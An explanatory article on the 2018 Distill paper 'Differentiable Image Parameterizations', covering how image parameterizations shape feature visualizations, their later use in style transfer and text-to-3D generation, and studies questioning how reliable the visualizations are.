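# "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" (2018) and the Reliability of Feature Visualization

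## Feature visualization and the 2018 Distill article

Feature visualization is a way of studying neural networks that recognize images. A researcher chooses one part of a network, and a computer builds an image to which that part responds as strongly as possible. The image is a clue to what the part detects. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, by Alexander Mordvintsev, Nicola Pezzotti, Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah, appeared in the online journal Distill in July 2018. It examined how the image depends on which numbers the computer adjusts while building it. Most people adjusted the colours of the pixels. The four authors also adjusted the strengths of waves that combine to form the image, the weights of a small neural network and the surface texture of a 3D model, and they got very different images. These options are useful for making better images, but they make it harder to treat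 an image as evidence about the network, since part of what it shows may come from the choice of numbers.

### Units and their activations

A digital image enters a classifier as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the kind discussed here, a layer slides a small block of weights (a filter) over its input grid and computes a weighted sum at every position. Each filter produces a map of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern and low values elsewhere. A single position in a channel is a neuron. "Unit" here means either a channel or a neuron, and a unit's activation is the strength of its response to a given image. Later layers apply their filters to the channels of earlier ones, and the last layer gives one score for each class,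 such as a breed of dog.

The network learns its filters through training, which adjusts the weights until the network labels photographs correctly but doesn't record what each unit detects. Much of the work on what units detect used Inception-V1, a 2014 classifier also called GoogLeNet. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) described the network's layers as detecting edges first, then textures, then patterns and parts of objects, though that description is itself based on feature visualizations.

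An alternative to building an image from scratch is to search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate a unit most strongly, called the unit's dataset examples. Correlated features make these examples hard to interpret. If every top photograph shows a dog on grass, the unit may respond to the dog, the grass or the two together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) gave this as a main reason for building images from scratch in *Feature Visualization*. They argued that an optimized image separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Optimization also lets a researcher explore questions that cannot be answered with a fixed collection, such as how an image would have to change to activate a second unit too.

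### Activation maximization

The usual way to make a feature visualization is activation maximization, an idea that Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. Write x for the image and a(x) for the unit's activation. The program starts with random noise as x and runs it through the network to get a(x). It then computes the gradient ∇a(x), which gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value grew slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains networks, supplies this gradient. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

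x ← x + η∇a(x)

The number η sets the step size. The program repeats the step hundreds or thousands of times, and the image gradually develops patterns that raise the activation.

The researcher chooses a(x), which can be the activation of one neuron or a whole channel, or the score for a class. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images. For classes, they preferred the raw score to the probability that the network computes from it, because an image can raise the probability of one class by making the other classes less likely.

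The procedure mostly fails when it is applied directly to pixels. Without constraints, optimization can produce images far from anything a camera could record. The unit responds strongly to the resulting image, but a person sees only noise that changes from one pixel to the next. Tuning the step size carefully does not fix this. Olah and colleagues did not claim to understand the noise fully, but they traced an important part of it to the way networks shrink an image as they process it. Many layers move their filters two or more pixels at a time, or keep one value from each small block. Some pixels therefore feed into more of the next layer's sums than their neighbours do, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and every optimization step adds a little of that pattern to the image. Olah and colleagues also saw a close relation between the noise and adversarial examples, which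 are images altered slightly to make a classifier err.

Researchers have tried several kinds of constraint. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, which suppresses noise but also real edges. Others confine the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. These results look the most like photographs, but it is unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the generator.

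Robustness transformations are a lighter remedy. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts, then computes the gradient for the altered version. This maximizes the average of a(t(x)) over random transformations t. A noise pattern that activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid adds little to this average, while a curve or an eye still activates the unit after a shift of a few pixels. *Feature Visualization* used modest settings. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by at most 5 percent, rotated it by at most 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding away. They combined this with the Fourier parameterization, which describes an image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, and reported that the combination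 gave better images than either method alone.

"Feature Visualization" (2017) ranks the method among the most promising and developed lines of research on making networks interpretable. The authors wanted its images to show "what a model is really looking for", but they thought the method would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself. Two of their own cases support this. For unit 143 of the layer mixed4a, the optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The authors then optimized several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so they concluded that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly agreed, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Unit 55 of mixed4e responded to cats,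 foxes and cars, which led the authors to doubt that single neurons are the right way to divide up a network.

### The argument of the 2018 article

By 2018 this line of work also had a popular side. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, traced it to Google's psychedelic images of 2015 and to DeepDream, the code behind them, which grew into a small art movement. DeepDream alters an image to strengthen whatever a whole layer already responds to. Also in 2015, Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge published neural style transfer, which optimizes an image until its activations match a photograph's in content and a painting's in style.

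Mordvintsev and colleagues pointed out that DeepDream, style transfer and feature visualization share one recipe. Each states a goal in terms of activations and then adjusts an image by gradient steps until it meets the goal. In nearly all such work the adjustable numbers were pixel values, but the recipe does not require this. Let θ be any set of numbers and g a rule that turns them into an image, so that x = g(θ). The numbers and the rule together form an image parameterization. If g is differentiable, meaning that one can compute how the image shifts when each number in θ shifts a little, then the chain rule gives the gradient for θ:

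∇a(g(θ)) = J(θ)ᵀ∇a(x)

Here J(θ) is the matrix of those shifts, and the gradient on the left is with respect to θ. Backpropagation already runs through the classifier to the image, and it can continue through g. Any differentiable mapping from parameters to an image will therefore work, which is the article's central claim. *Feature Visualization* had already used the Fourier parameterization, and earlier researchers had optimized images through generative networks. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* stated the idea in general form, added new cases and explained why the mapping matters.

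The choice of parameterization matters even though the goal a(x) stays the same. "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" gives four reasons, one of which is easier optimization. Suppose that g, the map from parameters θ to image x, is linear, so that x = Aθ for some matrix A. A gradient step on θ then changes the image by ηAAᵀ∇a(x), whereas a step on pixels changes it by η∇a(x). Changing the parameters thus has the same effect as multiplying the gradient by a matrix, a standard technique called preconditioning. With a good choice of A, the optimizer makes fast progress in directions where it would otherwise move slowly.

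Another reason is that the parameterization can affect where the optimizer ends up. A goal of this kind has many local optima, images that no small change can improve. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the optimizer reaches it. An invertible A leaves the optima where they are but changes the paths towards them, so some basins grow and others shrink. In practice, this effect is hard to distinguish from faster optimization. Olah and colleagues raised the problem in 2017 and left it open. Plain gradient descent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was only slow. But the Fourier parameterization seemed to reduce noise even without any other remedy, which suggests that it also changes which optimum the optimizer reaches.

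A mapping can also add constraints. If g can produce only some images, the optimizer finds the best image among those. The constraint can be as simple as a black border or as subtle as the style of a small network that paints the picture. Constraints keep noise out, but they make it hard to tell what comes from the classifier and what comes from the constraint, a drawback that "Feature Visualization" (2017) had noted for generative networks.

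The last reason is that the parameters can describe something other than an image. A classifier takes only flat images as input, but θ can hold the texture of a 3D object and g can render the object from some viewpoint. Because a single image shows only part of the object, the program generally picks a new random viewpoint at every step.

"Differentiable Image Parameterizations" supports its claims with example images, animations and 3D models, and reports no quantitative test. It does not measure whether one parameterization reaches higher activations than another across many units, or whether viewers learn more about a unit from the new pictures. Examples are useful evidence for a work presented as a tool for visualization and art, since readers can see that a method produces an attractive image. They are much weaker evidence that the image describes the unit correctly. The comparison of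 image quality is also informal. Olah and colleagues had written of their own images that fair comparisons are hard because each method needs its own settings.

### Authors and reviewers

Mordvintsev developed most of the techniques, and Olah developed the one that keeps a series of images aligned. Pezzotti and Schubert refined the final versions. Pezzotti also wrote the first draft of the text, and Schubert prepared most of the code that readers could run.

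Because Olah was also one of Distill's editors, the journal had Justin Gilmer oversee the review. The reviewers were Pang Wei Koh and two anonymous researchers, and the authors thanked all three for in-depth reports that had significantly improved the article. Distill ran its reviews as issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and made each article's repository public on publication, including the reviews.

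Arrangements like Gilmer's were common at the journal. Three weeks after the article appeared, *Distill Update 2018* (Distill, 2018) said that the journal's community was small, that many members knew one another, and that it often had to bring in independent acting editors. The editors later acknowledged criticism that the journal published too many articles by its own editors. *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) announced a pause that has since become indefinite, citing volunteer burnout and doubts about whether a journal was the right form for such work.

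### Lucid, Lucent and Xplique

Olah and Satyanarayan had released Lucid, an open-source library for TensorFlow, in March 2018, and the July article added six notebooks to it, one for each method. A notebook is a web page that mixes explanation with code. Readers could run these in a browser without installing anything, which made the pictures unusually easy to reproduce. Distill counted more than 6,000 readers who had opened notebooks from its articles by August 2018, about 3 percent of the people who had viewed those articles. In the style transfer notebook, Lucid's developers wrote that the Fourier parameterization with separated colours was so useful and stable that they had made it the library's default. They also ran the same style transfer on plain pixels, with and without robustness transformations, and found that a good result was much harder to reach.

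Lucid is no longer under development. Its volunteer maintainers never added support for TensorFlow 2, according to the project's page. The open-source software index Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived, with its last change in February 2023. In 2020, Lim Swee Kiat adapted the library for PyTorch, a rival framework, as Lucent, which Tom Lieberum later developed further. Lucent's documentation describes the project as active, and Ecosyste.ms records a change as late as March 2025. But the developer of a separate copy wrote that the original seemed abandoned and no longer ran with the standard libraries in Colab, Google's notebook service.

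*Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) presents a broader toolbox of the same name, mainly for TensorFlow, with three modules. One has more than 14 methods for marking the regions of an image that influenced a decision, one relates human concepts to a network's activations, and one makes feature visualizations of layers, channels or combinations of them. For feature visualization, the paper highlights Fourier preconditioning and robustness to transformations, which *Feature Visualization* had combined in 2017. On the package's page, *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*, the developers report partial support for PyTorch and recommend TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier because some methods may misbehave with newer versions.

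## The image parameterizations and how each works

### Waves and decorrelated colours

The Fourier parameterization, Lucid's default, represents an image as a sum of waves. It can produce every image that pixels can, since every grid of pixels has exactly one such representation. The inverse Fourier transform converts the waves into pixels. Before the transform, the program multiplies each wave's coefficient by a scaling factor, which determines how quickly the optimizer can change that wave.

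The GitHub user ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, adapted Lucid's code, including the rule for this factor:

s(f) = √(wh) / max(f, 1/max(w, h))

Here w and h are the image's width and height in pixels, and f is the wave's frequency in cycles per pixel. The term √(wh) is the same for all waves, so only the denominator affects their relative sizes. In a 128-pixel square image, the coarsest wave completes one cycle across the image, so its frequency is 1/128 and its factor, leaving out √(wh), is 128. The finest wave along one axis flips from each pixel to the next, so its frequency is 1/2 and its factor is 2. The coarsest wave's factor is therefore 64 times that of the finest wave along one axis, and about 90 times that of the finest diagonal wave.

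Plain gradient descent applies this factor twice. If a wave's coefficient is c, its strength in the image is sc. If G is the gradient of the activation with respect to that strength, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to c is sG. One step changes c by ηsG, where η is the learning rate, and so changes the wave's strength by ηs²G. For the same G, the strength of the coarsest wave changes 64² = 4,096 times as much as that of the finest. The images in *Feature Visualization* were made with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This roughly cancels one factor of s, so the ratio is closer to 64.

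The scaling favours coarse waves because they are stronger in photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The strength of a wave in a photograph is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. Olah and colleagues recommended coordinates in which natural images are uncorrelated and have equal energy in every direction. The Fourier transform provides such coordinates when the correlation between a pixel and its neighbour is the same everywhere in the image.

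Colours need separate treatment because a pixel's red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together. In ryanholbrook's version, a fixed 3×3 matrix converts three other numbers into red, green and blue. The first controls brightness by raising all three colours almost equally. The second moves red and blue in opposite directions, and the third moves green in the opposite direction to red and blue. Judging by the lengths of the matrix's columns, a unit change in the first number moves the colours 3.6 times as far as a unit change in the second and 7.5 times as far as one in the third. A logistic function then maps the results to between 0 and 1. *Feature Visualization* describes a Cholesky decomposition of the colour correlations, which would produce a triangular matrix, but the matrix in the code is not triangular and its name refers to a singular value decomposition. The difference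 is harmless because both methods factor the same correlations, so plain gradient descent would take the same steps with either.

Lucent has the same defaults. With these defaults, broad shapes appear early and pixel noise builds up slowly, though a fine pattern still grows if the gradient points toward it at every step. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deep Network with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* keeps the strength of every wave fixed.

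### Style transfer on networks other than VGG

Mordvintsev and colleagues used the Fourier parameterization to attack an old puzzle in style transfer. The method compares the activations of the optimized image with those of a content image, position by position. For style it compares Gram matrices. If F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k, the Gram matrix has the entries

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

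Summing over positions discards where a pattern occurs but keeps which channels are active together. Almost everyone computed these activations with VGG, a 2014 classifier from Oxford, because attempts with other networks kept failing. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists two existing explanations: VGG is large enough to keep information that other models discard, or other models lose spatial detail by shrinking the image too aggressively. The authors suspected that checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks were another cause. They replaced pixels with scaled waves, left the style transfer objective unchanged, and got attractive results with Inception-V1.

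This result is weak evidence for the checkerboard hypothesis. The successful run also used robustness transformations, which many style transfer programs lack, and the Fourier parameterization slows the growth of all fine patterns, whatever their cause.

*Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer* (Nakano, 2019) proposed a different cause. Classifiers rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to a person and change under tiny alterations of the image. VGG seemed to pick up fewer of them than other networks. If a style objective matches features that people cannot see, the result will not look like the style. Random shifts and rotations may weaken such features, which would explain the 2018 result. Nakano compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, with one trained to withstand adversarial examples. The robust network transferred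 style far better, nearly as well as VGG-19, though with more artifacts. The comparison was informal, since Nakano searched over settings for each image and chose each network's best output by eye.

It also left VGG unexplained, since VGG's predictions are only slightly more robust than ResNet's. In a reply published with the article, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues instead measured the robustness of single layers: how far a small change to an image can move a layer's output, relative to the usual distance between its outputs for two different images. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and the older AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. Style transfer mainly uses these early layers. When they ran style transfer with one layer at a time, it worked with the robust layers and failed with the later layers of VGG and AlexNet.

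In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) started from the fact that a VGG with random weights transfers style about as well as a trained one. This is hard to explain by what the network has learned, so its architecture must matter. They changed ResNet-50 one component at a time and traced most of its poor style transfer to its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Removing these connections improved style transfer drastically, and the gains vanished when they were put back into a VGG-like network.

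The connections let a large activation pass from layer to layer and grow, until a few channels dominate the Gram matrix. Optimizing an objective based on squared differences then mainly reproduces those peaks at the expense of the rest of the style. Wang and colleagues smoothed the activations with a softmax function inside the objective, without changing the network. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two images was closer to a given style. For the trained ResNet-50, the workers preferred the smoothed version 83 percent of the time. They also preferred it to ordinary VGG 67 percent of the time.

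These findings are only partly consistent. Nakano's robust ResNet kept its residual connections and still transferred style, so the connections do not always prevent style transfer. Inception-V1 has no residual connections, so they cannot be why it did badly with pixels. The evidence is strongest against the checkerboard hypothesis, because AlexNet and the robust ResNet both transferred style even though their images contained checkerboards or similar artifacts.

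### A shared part for a series of images

Researchers sometimes want to see how one unit's visualization changes into another's. They optimize a series of images, starting with an objective that includes only the first unit and shifting weight to the second with each image. Each image starts from different random noise, so an eye may appear at the top left of one image and in the middle of the next. These random differences in layout hide the smaller changes caused by the objective.

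The remedy in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* is to build each frame from a part of its own and a part common to all:

P_i = σ(P_unique,i + P_shared)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the shared part usually has a lower resolution. Every frame can still become any image, but optimizing each frame also changes the shared part, so large features tend to appear in the same place across frames.

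"Differentiable Image Parameterizations" illustrates the effect of a shared parameter with two variables, x and y, that each minimize L(z) = (z² − 1)². This function has minima at 1 and −1, so the pair has four solutions, and in two of them x and y have opposite signs. If x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1, the slope of L, which is 4z(z² − 1), is −1.5 at x and about 0.4 at y. Gradient descent on each variable separately raises x and lowers y, and they end at (1, −1). If instead x = u + s and y = v + s, with s shared, the slope for s is the sum of the two slopes, about −1.1. Then s rises at a rate of 1.1 while v falls at 0.4, so y rises overall. It crosses zero when x has reached about 0.8, and both variables end at 1.

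In this example, the shared term makes the two variables move together three times as easily as they move apart, but it does not guarantee that they align. If they start at x = 0.5 and y = −0.5, the slopes cancel, the shared term never moves, and the pair ends at (1, −1) as before.

The final animation in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* adds a penalty on differences between adjacent frames. Lucent's documentation describes a similar penalty, computed on activations, but notes that sharing part of the parameterization between frames works quite well by itself and that the penalty may be obsolete. The penalty also changes the objective, so a frame no longer shows only what its own mixture of units responds to. Because sharing and the penalty both align frames by design, a smooth transition between two images is not evidence that the two units respond to similar things.

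### Images from a small network

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that takes a point's coordinates (x, y) and returns its colour. Running it on every point of a grid produces an image. The optimizer changes only the network's weights, which are the image's parameters. Artists and researchers had mostly evolved CPPNs by selecting among random variations. Mordvintsev and colleagues instead backpropagated the gradient from the classifier through the image to the CPPN's weights.

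Lucent's default CPPN has eight hidden layers of 24 channels each, with 8,451 weights and biases in total. A 224-pixel square image has 150,528 colour values, about 18 times as many. Each weight affects the whole picture, so the optimizer cannot adjust one pixel without changing others, and pixel noise is nearly impossible to produce. During optimization, the main shapes appear before the details. The results have smooth, glowing bands of colour, which "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" compares to light-paintings, artworks made with coloured beams, prisms and mirrors. Blending the weights of two finished CPPNs produces an animation of one picture morphing into the other.

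A finished CPPN can produce an image at any resolution, because the program can run it on a finer grid to get a larger image. The classifier influenced only the points that the program sampled during optimization, so the extra detail in a larger image shows how the CPPN fills the gaps between them.

Deeper CPPNs give finer detail than shallow ones, and the activation function also changes how the image looks. CPPNs tend to produce smooth curves, for example, whatever unit is being visualized, so they are a poor choice for finding out whether a unit responds to such curves.

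### Transparency

A feature visualization of a single neuron normally fills the whole frame, even if the neuron's activation depends mostly on a small patch. The viewer cannot tell the patch from the filler. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* addresses this by giving each pixel an opacity α between 0 and 1, which the optimizer adjusts along with its colour. Before running the classifier, the program lays the semi-transparent image I over a background B:

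O = αI + (1 − α)B

The program draws a new random background at every step. If the background were always black, the optimizer could use transparent pixels as black ones. With random backgrounds, the image has to activate the neuron whatever shows through. "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" tested photographs and several kinds of noise as backgrounds, found no meaningful difference as long as they were random enough, and settled on smooth noise.

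An opaque image gives the optimizer full control, so it has no reason to leave anything transparent. The authors therefore multiply the activation by one minus the mean opacity:

new objective = a(O) × (1 − mean(α))

Suppose that a neuron responds to an eye that covers 10 percent of the image, and that the surrounding fur adds a little more.

| Opaque area | Mean opacity | Activation | New objective |
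|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Eye only | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Eye and some fur | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Whole image | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The eye alone scores higher because adding fur raises the activation by a ninth but almost halves the remaining transparency. In general, an area becomes opaque only if this raises the activation by a larger proportion than it lowers the remaining transparency. Transparent areas can therefore still contribute to the activation, but too little for their size. The product works as intended only when the activation is positive. When the activation is negative, more opacity raises the product toward zero, so optimization favors opacity instead of transparency.

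The method helps less when the objective is a whole channel. A channel contains neurons centred on nearly every part of the image, so optimizing for all of them fills the frame with copies of the same pattern and leaves little of the image irrelevant to the objective.

### Textures on 3D objects

A 3D model consists of a mesh of triangles and a flat image, called the texture, that covers them. A UV map assigns each corner of a triangle to a point in the texture. Optimizing a flat image in the usual way and then wrapping it around the object produces seams where the UV map cuts the surface into pieces, and patterns that point in random directions and vary in size.

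Mordvintsev and colleagues instead optimize the image a camera would record. At each step, the program places a camera at a random position, points it at the object's centre and renders an image. It computes the gradient for that image, then uses the UV map to carry the gradient from each pixel back to the point of the texture that supplied it. Adjacent patches of the object appear together in many views, even if they lie far apart in the texture, so the pattern continues across the cuts. The texture starts as a random Fourier parameterization and can have any resolution. The object's shape stays fixed, and areas that no view shows receive no direct gradient.

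The same procedure can transfer a painting's style to an object. The program renders each view twice, once with the original texture as the content image and once with the texture it is optimizing. At first, each view had to match the whole style by itself, which made the results crowded. A texture based on Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* had stars in every view. To fix this, the program keeps a moving average of the Gram matrices over recent views and compares that average with the painting's. The gradient still passes through the current view's matrix, so the program holds only one view in memory. Rendering several views per step would be more direct but would use more memory. The averaging made it possible to stylize images of more than 10 million pixels on one consumer graphics card.

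"Differentiable Image Parameterizations" uses the Stanford Bunny, a standard 3D model, as its test object. In the Van Gogh version, the bunny's eyes became star-like swirls but stayed in place, and the fur kept an orange tint from the original texture. A bunny in the style of Fernand Léger was also printed as a physical object.

### Later use in image and 3D generation

The general idea has been most productive in making pictures and objects. In *Neural Painters* (2019), Nakano trained a network to imitate a paint program so that gradients could pass through it, then optimized the brushstrokes. In *DreamFusion* (2022), Poole, Jain and colleagues used the idea to make 3D objects from text. They cite the 2018 article and use its term, "differentiable image parameterization", for a 3D scene together with its renderer.

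*DreamFusion* replaces the classifier with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to predict the noise in a noisy image from a caption and the image itself. The scene is a neural radiance field, a small network that returns the density and colour of any point in space. Like a CPPN, it stores its content in its weights, but it represents a volume. At each step the program renders the scene from a random camera with random lighting, adds a random amount of noise ε to the image x, and asks the diffusion model for its prediction ε̂. It then changes the scene's parameters θ against the gradient

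E[w(t)(ε̂ − ε) ∂x/∂θ]

where E is the average over noise, t is the noise level and w(t) is a weight. The last term is the matrix J(θ) from the general formula for image parameterizations. Poole and colleagues call this method score distillation sampling. They had first tried to minimize the diffusion model's own training loss, which failed to give realistic images even when the parameters were plain pixels. The gradient above leaves out the derivative of the diffusion model itself, which is expensive to compute and behaves badly at low noise levels.

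Unlike the 2018 method, *DreamFusion* optimizes shape as well as colour. It can therefore fail in a new way, by producing a flat board with a squirrel painted on it, which can look like a squirrel from some angles. To prevent this, Poole and colleagues render some views in plain white, so that the object has to match the caption by its shape alone. The parameterization only partly explains the results, because an earlier system, Dream Fields, had optimized radiance fields in much the same way and its objects tended to lack realism. The main change was to the objective, which in Dream Fields was based on CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text.

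Other researchers soon replaced the scene representation too. *Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* (2023) keeps the term and the gradient but describes the scene with many small, soft blobs called Gaussians. *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) treats the text embedding, the diffusion model and the 3D representation as interchangeable parts.

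Score distillation tends towards the most probable image, which limits variety. In *Diffusing Differentiable Representations*, Savani, Finzi and Kolter (2024) instead moved the diffusion model's whole sampling process from images to parameters. They reported better quality and diversity than existing techniques for images, panoramas and radiance fields. They also found that a parameterization implicitly constrains which samples are possible, and that accounting for this constraint made the results more consistent and detailed.

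*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) is closer to the original method because it uses no generative model. It makes an image from a text prompt by optimizing the image against three CLIP models at once, for only 100 steps. At each step it averages over 32 copies of the image with noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels, a much stronger version of the robustness transformations used in 2017.

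## Do networks process the pictures as they process photographs?

Unlike an image made for its own sake, which only has to look right, a feature visualization also has to help researchers understand how a network processes ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether it does. They posted the work in 2023 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

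Their results apply directly to the Fourier parameterization. They made their visualizations with Lucent, at 224 × 224 pixels, with the library's standard robustness transformations and usually 512 optimization steps. Their code does not set a parameterization, so Lucent used its default, the Fourier one.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can change its visualizations almost at will while its behaviour on photographs stays nearly the same. But few networks have been tampered with, so it matters more whether visualizations of ordinary networks are reliable.

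### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats differ, but most contain paws, ears and fur, so they should activate some of the same units on their way through a network. If a visualization of the class "cat" shows what the network responds to in those photographs, it should activate many of the same units too. Geirhos and colleagues used this as a sanity check, a test that any sound method ought to pass. They ran it on the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit's role is known because training assigns it a class.

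Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each. The network was trained on ImageNet, a labelled collection, and the photographs came from the part held back for testing. They left out any photograph that the network misclassified, then compared pairs of images at each of 138 layers and sublayers using the Spearman correlation between the two sets of activations. This measure replaces each activation with its rank and runs from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

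Raw correlations are hard to interpret, since even unrelated photographs have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled them. Let s be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, d the average between photographs of different classes, and v the average between a class's visualizations and its photographs. The score for a layer is

(v − d) / (s − d)

A score of 1 means that visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means that visualizations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if s is 0.30, d is 0.20 and v is 0.21, the score is 0.1.

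In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0. To the network, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The scores rose in the last third. Some rise was to be expected, because the optimizer had maximized the class score, which the last layers compute. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, two other measures of agreement, gave the same overall result.

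Low scores in the earliest layers would not matter much, because those layers respond to edges and simple textures, and a visualization of a cat can be useful without having the edges of a photograph. The scale is also less stable where s and d are close together, although Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers in which the two differed by less than 0.01. It is more serious that the scores stayed low in the middle layers, which *Feature Visualization* had described as responding to patterns and parts of objects.

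### Unfamiliar photographs as a control

A reviewer asked whether visualizations failed simply because they differ from the images in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard classifiers lose about 10 to 15 percent accuracy on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes.

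Geirhos and colleagues recalculated s and d from each collection and kept the old value of v. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in either collection still resembled one another far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. If unfamiliar images generally produced erratic activations, s would have fallen sharply and the visualizations would have scored much better on the new scale. They concluded that an ordinary shift in the data cannot explain the result, though a much larger shift still might.

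Because both photographs in each new pair came from the same collection, the control shows only that the network responds consistently to unfamiliar photographs of one kind of object. A fairer comparison with a visualization would measure how closely the activations for unfamiliar photographs match those for familiar ones. Comparing paintings or drawings of the ImageNet classes with photographs of those classes would be a harder test.

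### Layout, background and hidden units

The correlation also depends on where things are in the image. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values, from 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions, and the check compares them position by position. Suppose a channel responds to paws and covers only four positions. A photograph with a paw on the left gives the activations (5, 0, 0, 0), and a visualization with a paw on the right gives (0, 0, 0, 5). Both images contain a paw, but the correlation between their activations is −1/3.

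Differences in layout already lower s between photographs of the same class. But photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, while visualizations often scatter fragments of an object across the frame, so some of the low score may reflect composition rather than a difference in processing. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing images would separate these explanations, but Geirhos and colleagues report no such test.

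Background has a similar effect. Photographs of cats often include furniture, and units that respond to furniture count as much in the correlation as units that respond to paws. Olah and colleagues wanted visualizations to leave out such accompanying features, so even a perfect visualization might score below 1. It should still score well above 0, because it would share the features that distinguish cats from other classes.

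The check also covered only class units in one network. Geirhos and colleagues reasonably chose the last layer because its units have known roles, but researchers mostly want to use feature visualization to understand hidden units, whose roles nobody knows in advance. The result may not hold for those units. For example, a hidden unit in an early layer has far fewer layers between it and the image, so an optimizer has fewer unusual ways to activate it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

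### A method that passes

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check with Pearson correlation, again for class units, and conventional visualizations did badly again. The paper also tested a method that starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. The method keeps the Fourier parameterization and maximizes

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the unit's activation, h(x) is the set of activations in an earlier layer, and λ controls how strongly the optimizer must keep those activations close to the photograph's. At each step, the program applies the same random transformations to both images.

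With a moderate λ, the resulting images matched photographs of the class slightly better, on average, than the photographs matched one another. This is not very surprising, because the method rewards similar activations in one layer and the check measures similar activations. The result for λ = 0 is more informative. Without the penalty, images that had started as photographs drifted towards something like ordinary feature visualizations. Starting from a photograph and using a Fourier parameterization were therefore not enough to keep the activations natural.

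An image that passes the check can still be an unfaithful explanation. In one example in *Feature Accentuation*, the program started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the score for "school bus". The iguana acquired bus-like features, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the network had detected them in the original. The paper therefore adds a mask that limits the visible changes to regions of the original photograph that contributed to the unit's activation.

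Geirhos and colleagues give another example of how the check can miss an error. Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualization of cows on grass would pass the check because it would activate the network much as photographs do, but it would suggest that the unit detects cows. Dataset examples pass because they are photographs, and they can mislead in the same way.

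### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also ask how much a viewer could learn from a visualization if the optimizer worked perfectly. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer sees the images that give the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activation values, and must predict f(x) for a new image x.

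A viewer who predicts a unit's activation as halfway between its lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the visualizations guarantees a smaller error. For any unit, there is another with the same two visualizations for which the viewer's prediction is off by at least half the range on some image.

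The proof for functions of two inputs contains a small example. Imagine an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two units:

f = x₁ and g = 1 − x₂

| Image (x₁, x₂) | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Both units have a minimum at (0, 1) and a maximum at (1, 0), so the same two visualizations describe both. But the first unit depends only on the first pixel and the second only on the second pixel. At (1, 1), the first unit is fully active and the second is inactive. A viewer who predicts 0.5 there is off by 0.5 for both units, and any other prediction is further off for one of them.

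These units also have other minima and maxima, because f does not depend on x₂ and g does not depend on x₁. The ambiguity remains even when the minimum and maximum are unique. The functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂) each have a single minimum at (0, 1) and a single maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 0.9 and the second equals 0.1.

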